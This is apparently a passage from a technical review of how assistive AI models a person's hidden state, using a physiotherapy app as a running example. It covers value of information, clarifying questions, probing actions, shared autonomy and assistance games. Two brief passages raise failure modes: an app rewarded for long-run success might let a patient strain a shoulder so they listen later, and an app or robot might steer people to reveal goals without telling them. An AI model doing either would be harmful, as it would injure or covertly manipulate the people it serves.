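| Burden fluctuates | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Person chooses partly at random | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Distance to quitting is wrong | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

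The simple model performed well under most small departures. Under large ones, it often lost its advantage but rarely did much worse than the alternatives. The clear exception is the last row, where the assistant misjudges how far the person is from the goal. This puts the windows in the wrong place, so even small errors make the chainworld worse than the best alternative. A therapy app could make this kind of mistake if it counted completed sessions while the patient counted nights without pain.

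Each test changed only one thing, so the table doesn't show what happens when burden fluctuates and the app also measures progress badly. The fluctuations were also independent from one step to the next, so the tests don't cover a sore week, in which each bad day leads to another.

The model also can't represent that kind of carry-over for the assistant's own actions, because Nofshin and colleagues avoid a POMDP by assuming that those actions have no delayed effects. They acknowledge that this assumption conflicts with habituation, the well-documented tendency of repeated prompts to lose their effect. If the tenth badge works less well than the first, the patient has a hidden level of weariness that the assistant should track. The patient in the model also doesn't learn from experience.

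The authors also say the chainworld has not been verified psychologically. In 2025, Nofshin reported that a study with real users was under way. It was on language learning because participants are easier to recruit for that than for physical therapy.

### Impatience that isn't exponential

The chainworld discounts future rewards exponentially, by the same factor at every step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience suggesting that people and animals discount hyperbolically instead. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + kt) of its full worth, where a larger k means more impatience. That fraction falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

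One widely adopted explanation of hyperbolic discounting, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), is that a delayed reward may disappear before it arrives, at a constant but unknown rate. Exponential discounting would be right if people knew the rate. When they don't, each day the reward survives is evidence that the rate is low, so an eleventh day of waiting reduces the reward's value by a smaller proportion than the first. Averaging the exponential curves over an exponential distribution of rates with mean k gives exactly the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt).

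Hyperbolic discounting explains why people make plans and then break them, which exponential discounting can't. Suppose that k = 1 and that a session's effects are worth −3 on the day and 5 the day after. On Monday, the patient values Tuesday's session at −3/2 + 5/3, or about 0.17, and plans to do it. On Tuesday, the same session is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5, and the patient skips it. An exponential patient with a discount factor of 0.5 would value the session at −0.25 on Monday and −0.5 on Tuesday, so they would never plan to do it.

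The equation for solving an MDP assumes that a person will later make the choices they now expect to make, which is false when people break their plans. Nofshin describes exact hyperbolic planning as computationally intractable, so an assistant has to approximate it.

An assistant may learn to help someone better by using a less accurate model of them. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated people in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*. In Nofshin's account of the results, assistants learned better policies during their interactions when they modelled hyperbolic discounters as exponential ones than when they used a hyperbolic approximation.

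The chain from earlier suggests how that could happen. A hyperbolic patient with k = 1, a goal worth 10 and a burden of 1 values pursuit at about 0.67 from three steps away and about −0.08 from four. This patient exercises only when three or fewer steps away, as does an exponential patient with a discount factor between about 0.58 and 0.71. An app that only had to predict unprompted exercise could therefore assume the wrong discount curve and make no mistakes.

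The choice of curve matters more if it affects which kinds of help the app considers. For example, asking the patient on Monday to commit to Tuesday's session may be the most useful thing the app could do for a hyperbolic planner, but it is pointless for an exponential planner, who will want the same thing on both days.

### Engagement that rises and falls

With either curve, the patient of the chainworld is the same person every morning. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model a person whose readiness to follow recommendations changes, partly because of the recommendations. They call this readiness engagement and represent it by a single number x, which can be positive or negative. If the app recommends one kind of treatment, engagement changes from one day to the next by the equation

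xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + c dₜ + wₜ

where u is 1 if the app makes a recommendation and 0 if it doesn't, d is 1 if the patient follows it, and w is random noise. The persistence a says how much of today's engagement survives until tomorrow. The effect of being asked is b, which is negative if requests are a burden, and c is the effect of following the recommendation, which can be positive if it builds a habit or negative if it is tiring. The probability that the patient follows a recommendation is 1/(1 + exp(−(x + μ))), where μ is higher for treatments that the patient finds easier to accept. With several treatments, each has its own b, c and μ, and the app can recommend at most one a day.

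Because b and c are separate, a request can either raise or lower engagement. Suppose b = −0.5, c = 0.8 and μ = 0. Each request subtracts 0.5 from tomorrow's engagement, and complying adds 0.8. On average, a request raises engagement if the probability of complying is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and lowers it if the probability is below that. At x = 1 the patient complies with probability 0.73, so asking helps. At x = −1 the probability is 0.27, so each request tends to make the next one less likely to succeed. An app that looked only one day ahead would still ask every day, because the patient can follow a recommendation only if the app makes one.

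The app has to learn a, b, c and μ for each patient. Pulick and colleagues prove that the errors in its estimates shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days, so halving the errors takes four times as long. This holds only if the app chooses some recommendations at random, because it can't learn how a request affects an unwilling patient if it only asks willing ones.

The guarantee is of little use for three months of therapy because it applies only after a minimum number of days. For an app with three treatments, that minimum is more than 150 years, even with the most favourable values the theorem allows. Worst-case bounds are often very loose, and Pulick and colleagues suspect that theirs is loose in how it depends on the number of treatments. The theorem shows that the parameters can be learned in principle, but simulations are needed to estimate how fast an app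 would learn them in practice.

Random recommendations are costly in treatment, so the researchers also designed an algorithm, UCB-BOLD, that explores more selectively:

1. Estimate the patient's parameters from the data so far, and work out how uncertain the estimates are.
2. Add a bonus to the reward for each recommendation, which is larger when its effects are less certain.
3. Find the policy that would be best for a patient with the estimated parameters and these inflated rewards.
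4. Follow that policy until enough new data has come in, then start again.

The bonus makes the algorithm try things that might turn out well, and it shrinks as the algorithm learns. The total shortfall compared with the best possible policy grows about as fast as √T, so the average shortfall per day approaches zero.

To make their simulated patients plausible, Pulick and colleagues fitted their model to data from a trial in which 16 people received prompts at work to stand up or take a short walk. In the fitted model, prompts appeared to lower engagement, particularly prompts to walk, and complying appeared to raise it. These estimates were quite uncertain because the trial had so few participants. The researchers then simulated 100 patients for 730 days each, adding an invented third action that motivates the patient but has no direct health benefit.

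On a scale where the best possible policy scores 0 and random recommendations score about 1, UCB-BOLD had an average shortfall of 0.13 for the half of patients each algorithm served worst, compared with 0.37 for the best rival. For the worst-served 5%, the figures were 0.30 and 0.66. The pattern was similar over 180 days, closer to the length of a real course of therapy.

For some patients, and in certain conditions for about half of them, planning ahead hardly helped. A single action was nearly always best for them, so a rule that always recommended the same treatment, or one that considered only the current day, did about as well. Planning helped more when patients' engagement lasted from day to day or reacted strongly to requests. But the simulated patients all followed the equation that UCB-BOLD assumes, and the competing methods did not have that equation. The researchers say they did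 not use the trial to test whether the equation is right. They also fitted it to hourly data and then ran it in daily steps, and engagement could easily persist more or less from day to day than from hour to hour.

The algorithm also needs x as an input. Pulick and colleagues assume that patients report their engagement in a daily check-in and that no report is missing or wrong. The trial had no such reports, so the researchers had to infer engagement when they fitted the model.

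Both halves of this assumption could cause problems. Noisy reports make engagement look less persistent than it is. If noise accounted for a fifth of the variation in the reports, a true persistence of 0.5 would look like about 0.4, and the app would overestimate how quickly a discouraged patient recovers. Missing reports are probably worse, because the patients who skip a check-in are likely to be those whose engagement has fallen.

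### When the patient stops answering

An app can learn from a missing survey. If half of its patients find it useful and complete its weekly survey 90% of the time, while the other half complete it 40% of the time, a missing survey lowers the probability that a patient finds the app useful from 0.5 to about 0.14. An app that waited for an answer before updating would leave the probability at 0.5. An app that averaged only the answers it received would overestimate how many patients find it useful, because 69% of the completed surveys would come from those who do.

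*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this reasoning, built for a forthcoming trial called ADAPT. The trial will enrol 150 people in cardiac rehabilitation. For about 75 of them, the system will decide twice a day, six days a week, whether to suggest some activity, which adds up to 432 decisions per person over 36 weeks. The system is meant to improve how people feel about being active, but a survey measures this at most once a week, so the system will have no more than 36 results per person to learn from.

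The system tracks two hidden quantities: how the person feels about activity and how useful they find the app. It represents its belief about the first as a set of weighted guesses. A full 12-question survey determines the value for that week, and a three-question version narrows the guesses. If it has neither, the system relies on step counts and on how pleasant the person expects their next activity to be.

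The second quantity, perceived utility, has no direct measure. In the model behind the simulations, the probability of completing the weekly survey depends on perceived utility, so both an answer and a missing answer shift the estimate. For the trial itself, Liu and colleagues reduce this to a simpler rule:

utility this week = 0.915 + 0.119 × utility last week + 0.318 × page views + 0.232 × device wear + 0.905 × daily check-ins

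Page views are standardised, and the last two terms are the share of days last week on which the person wore the activity tracker and the share on which they completed a check-in. If someone goes from answering every daily check-in to answering half, their estimate falls by about 0.45. Last week's estimate has a small weight, so the rule mostly reflects recent behaviour.

The rule leaves out the weekly survey because its fitted weight was zero, both for whether people completed it and for how useful they said the app was. The researchers had only their fuller model's estimates of perceived utility to fit the rule to, so the zeros mean that the daily signals already contained what the survey added to those estimates. They don't show that asking is pointless, because the estimates may not match what people really think of the app.

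This system can represent the delayed harm that the chainworld leaves out. A suggestion may make activity more pleasant and so improve the survey result at the end of the week. If it also annoys the person, they open the app less, find it less useful, and respond worse the following week, so the harm appears in the survey a week after the benefit.

People may skip a survey for more than one reason, however. Liu and colleagues assume that, once the system has accounted for perceived utility and the person's past record, a missing survey gives no further information about how the person feels about activity. This could be badly wrong for the shoulder patient. Someone who had a painful week may not want to answer questions about exercise, and the system would attribute the missing survey to annoyance with the app. It might then send fewer suggestions, which could be reasonable, but it wouldn't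 alert the physiotherapist to the pain.

The data also came from people who usually answered the surveys. To build the simulator, the researchers started with 43 people who had completed 12 weeks of an earlier trial, which left out anyone who had dropped out. They then excluded eight for lack of data, including some who had never completed a weekly or a daily survey, and seven whose feelings about activity were too positive to leave much room for improvement. Data from the remaining 28 may poorly predict how people behave when they are about to quit.

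The simulator reproduced those 28 people fairly well, with 90% to 98% of the real measurements inside its 95% ranges. Liu and colleagues used it to test versions of the learning algorithm against two simple policies, never sending suggestions and sending them at random half the time. Neither the standard version nor one that received extra reward when perceived utility rose did better than random. The only version that beat random also split each week's result among that week's twelve decisions, using the steps and check-ins that followed each one. Its advantage was small unless the researchers made the effect of suggestions on activity stronger than it had been in the earlier trial.

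## How does uncertainty about a person change what the assistant does?

Even an app with a good model of its patient may be unable to tell whether the patient skipped a session one evening because of low motivation or pain. It still has to choose a response. It can encourage the patient, lighten the exercise, ask what happened, try something that will reveal the cause, pick an exercise that suits either cause, or leave the patient alone. The best choice depends on the probability the app assigns to each cause and on how bad each mistake would be.

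With a more serious injury than in the earlier example, encouraging the patient might be worth 10 if the cause is low motivation and −20 if it is pain. Lightening the exercise might be worth −2 if the cause is low motivation and 8 if it is pain. If b is the probability of pain, encouragement has an expected value of 10 − 30b and lightening has −2 + 10b. The two are equal at b = 0.3, so the app should encourage the patient only when it estimates the probability of pain to be lower than that.

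### What an answer is worth

At b = 0.5, lightening is the better choice, with an expected value of 3 compared with −5 for encouragement. Now suppose the app can ask the patient and the answer is always right. Half the time the cause will be low motivation, and the app will choose encouragement, which has a value of 10. The other half it will be pain, and the app will choose lightening, which has a value of 8. The average is 9, so the answer raises the expected value by 6, from 3 to 9.

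Real answers are less reliable. If the answer is right 80% of the time under either cause, "it hurts" raises the app's belief that pain is the cause to 0.8, where lightening has an expected value of 6. "I can't be bothered" lowers it to 0.2, where encouragement has an expected value of 4. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected value after asking is 5, which is 2 more than without asking. The app should ask only if that gain outweighs the demand on the patient's time and patience.

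The general formula for the value of information is

VOI = Σₒ P(o | b) maxₐ Σₛ bₒ(s) U(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(s, a)

where U(s, a) is the worth of action a in hidden state s, and bₒ is the belief after answer o. The first term is what the app can expect if it chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now. If asking changes nothing except the belief, the difference can't be negative, because the app is free to ignore the answer. It is zero when the same action would be best after every possible answer.

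| Belief in pain | Better action now | Expected value now | Worth of a perfect answer | Worth of an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Encourage | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Either | 1.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | Lighten | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | Lighten | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Lighten | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

An answer is most useful when the probability of pain is 0.3, where the two actions are equally good, rather than at 0.5, where the cause is most uncertain. At 0.7, if answers are right 80% of the time, asking would bother the patient for no benefit. Even "I can't be bothered" would lower the probability only to about 0.37, and the app would still lighten the exercise.

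The value of a patient's answers depends on which mistakes they contain, as well as how many. The patient who types "it hurts" nine times in ten when in pain and three times in ten as an excuse is also right 80% of the time at b = 0.5, but this patient's answers are worth 2.8 instead of 2. They are worth more because most of the errors lead the app to lighten a session needlessly, which is 12 worse than the best choice, while pushing an injured patient is 28 worse. It is therefore still worth asking a patient who sometimes invents pain.

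These figures also count only today's decision. Given the earlier probabilities of pain persisting or setting in overnight, a perfect answer today would put the probability of pain tomorrow at 0.8 or 0.1, compared with 0.45 without an answer. If the app's choice today doesn't affect the cause, the answer is worth another 4 tomorrow. This benefit shrinks as the answer goes out of date.

### Asking, or acting and waiting for a correction

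An assistant that works in ordinary language faces many more possibilities than two, and nobody has given it a table of payoffs. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present REVOIR, a method that approximates the same calculation with a language model. When a user asks an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

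1. The model writes five guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation.
2. It drafts five clarifying questions and simulates how a user with each of those intentions would answer them.
3. For each simulated answer, it revises the guesses, drafts a reply and scores how well that reply would serve the user.
4. It averages the scores and subtracts the costs of reading the question and writing the answer. It asks the best question only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

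The value of acting now includes the user's ability to correct a wrong response, which many earlier methods left out. For example, the therapy app could propose a lighter session and let the patient object. Suppose that the patient's replies are always right, and that having to answer a question or make a correction reduces the value by 1. At b = 0.5, asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8, while proposing the lighter session is worth 8.5 because the patient has to reply only half the time. This works only if the correction comes before the harm, as when the patient turns down a proposed session. Finding out halfway through a session that the shoulder can't take it is too late.

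Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions with several reasonable meanings. With a small language model, its best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. A version designed only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never reached 0.54. Answering straight away scored 0.49 and a model shown the right answer scored 0.62, so there wasn't much room to improve. A simpler method, a majority vote among 20 attempts, did slightly better than REVOIR with about as many questions but needed much more computation.

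REVOIR's advantage was clearer when users could correct the answers. It scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, while every other method used more than before. The version that only reduced uncertainty scored 0.58 but needed 6.9.

In a second test, an assistant prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Always asking also did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

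Language models simulated all the users in these tests. People checked the simulation and scoring only for the first test, where they agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The tests therefore show that REVOIR can weigh up questions, but they don't show that it correctly estimates how much a question bothers someone.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss useful pairs of questions. Suppose the therapy app has two questions whose answers are independent and each right 65% of the time. At b = 0.5, neither question is worth anything alone, because a single answer can lower the belief only to 0.35. Two answers pointing to low motivation would lower it to about 0.22, so the pair is worth about 0.8, but an app that considered one question at a time would ask neither.

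### Reducing uncertainty for its own sake

Many methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief. This measure doesn't account for what the assistant will do with the answer. In the therapy example, an answer that is 80% accurate has the same information gain at a belief of 0.3 as at 0.7, but the table shows it is worth 5 at 0.3 and nothing at 0.7. Information gain is still popular because it can be calculated without payoffs, and it works well when most of what is uncertain also matters to the task.

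Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used information gain to train a small model to write questions for customer-service agents to ask. The reward for each question was how much the user's reply raised the model's log-probability of the user's true goal. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions. With a more forthcoming user, the model could have earned rewards for vague ones.

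Across five agents, questions from the trained model raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps. In one comparison, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with the trained model's questions. Before training, the same model asked about three times as many questions, and the agent completed 14.9% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no questions.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the right final answer, rather than the probability of the user's goal. This is closer to the value of information, since a question about a detail that doesn't affect the answer earns nothing. A second reward uses labels marking which queries are ambiguous to teach the model when to ask. On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87%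 of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. A model given only a prompt inviting it to ask when necessary asked less often on ambiguous queries (33%) than on clear ones (41%).

Even the trained model would interrupt many people needlessly. Only about 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of its questions would go to users whose queries were already clear. The users here were simulated too, so the results don't reflect how much the questions would annoy real people.

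The person may also not have the information the assistant needs. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps of simulated customer service and found that 89.1% involved facts about the world, such as the details of a booking, while 10.9% involved what the user wanted. Their system generates several possible user goals and works out the next action for each. It asks the user if the actions differ, and looks for evidence elsewhere if the next action would be unclear even with the goal settled. The system completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps.

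Those proportions come from shops and airlines. A therapy app would probably need to ask its user more often, but the distinction is still useful. The app can check the patient's calendar to see whether they were travelling, and the physiotherapist's notes to see whether some soreness is normal at this stage. It should save its questions for things only the patient knows.

### Acting so that the reaction is informative

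An assistant can also learn about a person by doing something and watching how they react. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous car that nudges towards a human driver's lane to find out how that person drives. An attentive driver will brake, while a distracted one will carry on. At a junction, the car might inch forward for the same reason.

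Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains how the car chooses these movements. It picks the sequence of actions u that maximises

R(u) + λ (H(b) − E[H(b′)])

where R(u) is the reward the car expects if its current estimate of the driver is right, H(b) is the entropy of its belief about the person's driving style, and b′ is the belief after the driver reacts. The term in brackets is the information gain, and λ sets how much reward the car will give up for it. A car that could solve the full POMDP would need no λ, because the plan itself would gather information exactly when that paid off. The full problem is too hard to solve, so the designer has to choose λ, and the car will sometimes probe a driver whose style makes no difference to its route.

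Sadigh and colleagues report that this approach estimated people's internal state significantly better than passive observation, both in simulation and in a study with people. The study is one of the few results here with human participants, but it measured how well the method estimated their internal state, not how well it helped them.

The therapy app can probe much more gently than the car. Suppose it suggests some leg exercises in place of today's shoulder session. A patient who is motivated but has a sore shoulder does them with probability 0.8, and an unmotivated patient does them with probability 0.2. The patient's reaction is then exactly as informative as the 80% answer, so at b = 0.5 it is worth 2, minus the cost of delaying the shoulder work by a day. Urging the patient to do the full shoulder session would also be revealing, but at a cost of 20 if the shoulder hurts. (A patient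 who is both sore and unmotivated would skip the leg exercises too, and the app would wrongly infer that nothing hurt.)

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for what they call critical decision points. These are states in which a person's next action is most revealing, because people with different goals would act differently. For example, a person and a robot might have gathered the ingredients that a salad and a stew share. The robot then fetches whatever is still missing and leaves the next step to the person, who reveals the dish by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan.

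The robot scores each possible future on how revealing the person's next move would be and on how many of the candidate dishes the robot's actions would suit. The second score favours steps such as collecting water, which are rarely wasted. When the robot does these general tasks, fewer are left for the person, who soon has to do something specific to one dish.

In simulated cooking with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method added only 0.70 unnecessary steps. An adaptation of Sadigh and colleagues' method added 7.02, partly because it committed too early to specific steps. In a demonstration with a real robot, for instance, the adaptation fetched an onion for a smoothie. The demonstration covered only two recipes, and one of the researchers played the human, so it shows that this method runs on a robot but is weak evidence of how ordinary people would respond.

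The method assumes that the robot has a complete list of goals and that the person keeps the same goal throughout, but not that the person wants to reveal it. Ghose and colleagues also used it in a game of hide-and-seek, in which the robot steered the hider towards places where the hider's next move would reveal their plan. A patient might reasonably object to an app that steered them in this way without telling them.

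### Helping before the goal is clear

The robot is also hedging when it collects water, which means it chooses an action that is reasonably good under several possibilities. Suppose the therapy app can offer gentle stretching, which is worth 4 whether the patient is in pain or unmotivated. Stretching is the best choice whenever the app's probability that the patient is in pain is between 0.2 and 0.6. An app that first settled on a cause and then acted on it would never suggest stretching, because another action is always better when the cause is known.

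A good hedge also makes asking less useful. At b = 0.5, the option to suggest stretching raises the app's expected value without an answer from 3 to 4. This reduces the value of a perfect answer from 6 to 5, and of an 80% accurate answer from 2 to 1. If the burden of asking is 1.5 and the answer would be 80% accurate, the app should suggest stretching when that option is available and ask otherwise.

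Researchers have developed this idea for shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps. A common approach is to predict the person's goal and help only once the prediction is confident, which can leave the person without help for much of the task. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead pick the action with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals. In terms of rewards, the rule is

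a* = argmaxₐ Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s, a)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then doing the best thing for goal g from there on. If a person might be reaching for either of two cups that stand close together, the robot can move the arm towards both and leave the choice until later. As the belief settles on one cup, the help becomes specific to it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) stresses that this makes assistance useful even while the goal is unknown.

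The rule is fast because it requires solving only one ordinary planning problem for each goal, not a POMDP. But each Q_g is calculated as if the robot will know the goal from the next step on, so an action scores no higher for reducing uncertainty about the goal.

The therapy app shows how this can go wrong. Suppose b = 0.5 and the app has to choose once between encouraging and lightening, but can delay the choice for a day by asking or waiting. The rule assumes that the app will know the cause tomorrow whether it asks or waits. It values waiting at 9 and asking at 9 minus the penalty for asking, so the app waits. The next day the app knows no more, the calculation gives the same result, and it waits again.

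This matters less when someone is steering a robot, because each movement of the controls gives new evidence about the goal even if the robot does nothing to gather it. In the 2015 user study, people using the method finished tasks faster and with less input than when they used a system that predicted one goal and blended its help with their commands. But they disagreed about which system they preferred, because the faster one gave them less control. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports that the method also improved efficiency in a later feeding task. A skipped session, by contrast, may give no evidence about its cause, so an app that used this rule would need a separate way to decide when to ask.

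### Leaving the person alone

Each question or piece of advice also uses up some of the person's attention. Designers can include this as a fixed penalty, but in Steyvers and Mayer's model it arises from the person's hidden engagement, defined as the probability that the person follows the assistant's advice.

In the model, the best policy withholds advice on familiar decisions, because the user always gets those right and unnecessary advice makes later advice less effective. Without advice, the user gets unfamiliar decisions right 30% of the time. Each unnecessary piece of advice cuts engagement by 30%, so five in a row reduce it from 1 to about 0.17. If an unfamiliar decision comes next, perfect advice gives the user only a 42% chance of getting it right, instead of 100% at full engagement. Advice that prevents an error raises engagement again, but closes only 30% of the gap to full engagement.

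In a single run, that policy led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice. When Steyvers and Mayer compared the policies more systematically with the same settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. Staying silent at the right times therefore improved on constant advice by about three percentage points, far less than the 18.5 points by which constant advice improved on no advice.

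The value of selective advice also depends on how often the user decides correctly. When users got 90% of familiar decisions right, selective advice beat constant advice by about two points. When they got 80% right, the best policy was to advise every time, because preventing those errors mattered more than preserving the user's attention. Unlike the assistant in the model, a real one sometimes gives bad advice, which would be another reason to stay silent when it is unsure.

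The model assumes that a user who makes a mistake without advice becomes more engaged, which would be dangerous in a therapy app because the assistant could in principle gain by letting people fail. The best policy seems not to have done this with the standard settings, since it gave advice about half the time, which is how often decisions were unfamiliar. But an app rewarded only for long-run success might let a patient strain a shoulder so that they would listen next time. Its designers would need to rule that out directly, for example by giving injuries a large negative reward.

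### Acting on a best guess

The assistant needs its full belief to decide sensibly whether to ask, probe, hedge or hold back, but software often discards most of it. For instance, one program may estimate the probability of pain but pass only the more likely cause to a second program, which chooses the action. The second program then has to act on that cause, even when the action suited to the other cause has the higher expected value, and it can't calculate whether asking a question would be worthwhile.

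*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) reports that health apps that used sensors to time their messages routinely made this mistake at the time. It measures the mistake's effect in a simulation of an app that encourages people to walk. At each of up to 50 moments, the app can send nothing, a general message, a message for someone who is stressed, or a message for someone who isn't. A message that fits the person's state adds up to 200 steps, and a general one adds up to 50. A message for the wrong state adds none and makes the person more likely to abandon the app, and three of these in a row make them leave.

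The app doesn't know whether the person is stressed, but a simulated sensor provides evidence. Karine and colleagues trained two kinds of learning algorithm, first with the sensor's best guess and then with its probabilities. When the best guess was wrong 17% of the time, using the probabilities increased the total by about 760 steps per episode for one algorithm and about 510 for the other. For comparison, the total was about 3,000 steps for an app that always knew the person's state. With the probabilities, the algorithms could send tailored messages when the evidence was clear and often send nothing when it wasn't. With only a best guess, they couldn't tell whether the evidence was clear, so they sent more messages that didn't fit and lost more users.

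The advantage was statistically significant for both algorithms at error rates from 10% to about 30%. At 41%, there was no significant difference. At that rate the sensor did little better than a coin toss, so its probabilities were usually close to 50% and added little information.

The researchers then hid how accustomed the person had become to the messages and how close they were to leaving. This halved the reward earned by the algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, from about 3,000 to about 1,500, even when it had perfect information about stress. The other algorithm, REINFORCE, lost only a little. It adjusts its policy based on the results of whole episodes, and its mathematics still holds when part of the state is hidden.

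That robustness required a lot of training. REINFORCE was trained on 15,000 simulated episodes and the other algorithm on 1,000. Karine and colleagues present their results as upper limits on what an app with realistic amounts of data could achieve.

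## What changes when the person knows the assistant is learning?

A patient who knows that the therapy app learns from their behaviour has a reason to behave differently. On a day when their shoulder hurts, they might do leg exercises they would otherwise have skipped, just to show that they haven't lost interest. An app that assumes the patient is acting alone would miss what the patient meant to show.

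### One reward function, two decision-makers

An assistance game gives the person and the assistant the same reward function but lets only the person see it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as an MDP with two decision-makers. Both see the state s, and the human's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ together determine the probabilities of the next state. The game also needs:

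- Θ, the possible values of θ, a fixed description of what the person wants that only the person observes;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both receive;
- P₀, the starting probabilities of s and θ, which both know.

The assistant and the person both get more reward if the assistant works out θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, although neither is written into the rules. In a hidden-goal MDP, by contrast, the person is part of the environment and has no reason to teach.

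Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes the person ignores the observer. Someone who ignores a watching robot and just makes coffee efficiently won't show it where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward function it infers, because it would then try to get coffee for itself.

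A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each side. Finding the best pair is extremely hard when both sides have private information, but here the only private information is θ. The game therefore reduces to a POMDP in which the assistant only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ. This POMDP is still large because each of its actions is a rule for what the person would do for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve it that takes exponentially less computation and doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational.

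### Giving something up in order to teach

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples, without knowing how slight it was, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person gave up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

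In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot should therefore infer from that choice that the person likes them about equally. If the person were acting alone, the same choice would imply that they liked them exactly equally.

The researchers also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 different reward functions. A demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went to the best spot and stayed there. One who was teaching also visited the other good areas, and the robot later did significantly better. The simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, but few patients would know how an app learns.

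### Two goals and one ambiguous action

Suppose the patient and the app choose the last two exercises of a session together. The patient picks first, then the app, and each pick can be a stretch or a strengthening exercise. The patient wants either two stretches or one of each, and the app starts with a probability of 0.2 that the patient wants two stretches.

The patient picks a stretch. If the app assumes that the patient is acting alone, it reasons that someone who wants two stretches would always do this, while someone who wants one of each wouldn't care about the order and would do it half the time. The probability of two stretches rises to

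0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

so the app adds a strengthening exercise. If the patient had started with strengthening, the app would have been certain that they wanted one of each and would have added a stretch. A patient who wants two stretches can't get them either way.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a block-building task with this structure in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* and call the limit an inference ceiling. Here, the patient cannot overcome this limit when the starting probability is below one third, however carefully they choose.

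The way out is that a patient who wants one of each loses nothing by starting with strengthening, which leaves the app in no doubt. If all such patients do so, starting with a stretch can only mean two stretches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm arrives at this convention in four steps:

1. Work out what a patient would pick if they ignored the app.
2. Work out how an app that assumed such a patient would respond, allowing for occasional random errors.
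3. Work out what a patient who anticipated those responses would pick.
4. Interpret the real patient's choice as coming from the patient in step 3, and respond as well as possible.

The random errors in step 2 break the tie. Suppose each right exercise is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. With the app's own rationality parameter at 1, a patient who wants one of each can expect 1.76 by starting with strengthening and 1.32 by starting with a stretch, because the app errs less often when it is certain.

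Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four steps give an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and the person can send it without giving up any reward. The computation is about as fast as planning with a known goal. The office-supplies example doesn't meet the second condition, since the person has to give up some reward to teach the assistant.

The result also depends on the patient choosing very carefully. If the patient's rationality parameter is 10, picking a stretch raises the app's belief in two stretches from 0.2 to about 0.95. If the parameter is 1, the belief rises only to about 0.31, and the app makes the same mistake as before. The tests were simulations, so they don't show whether people would settle on the convention.

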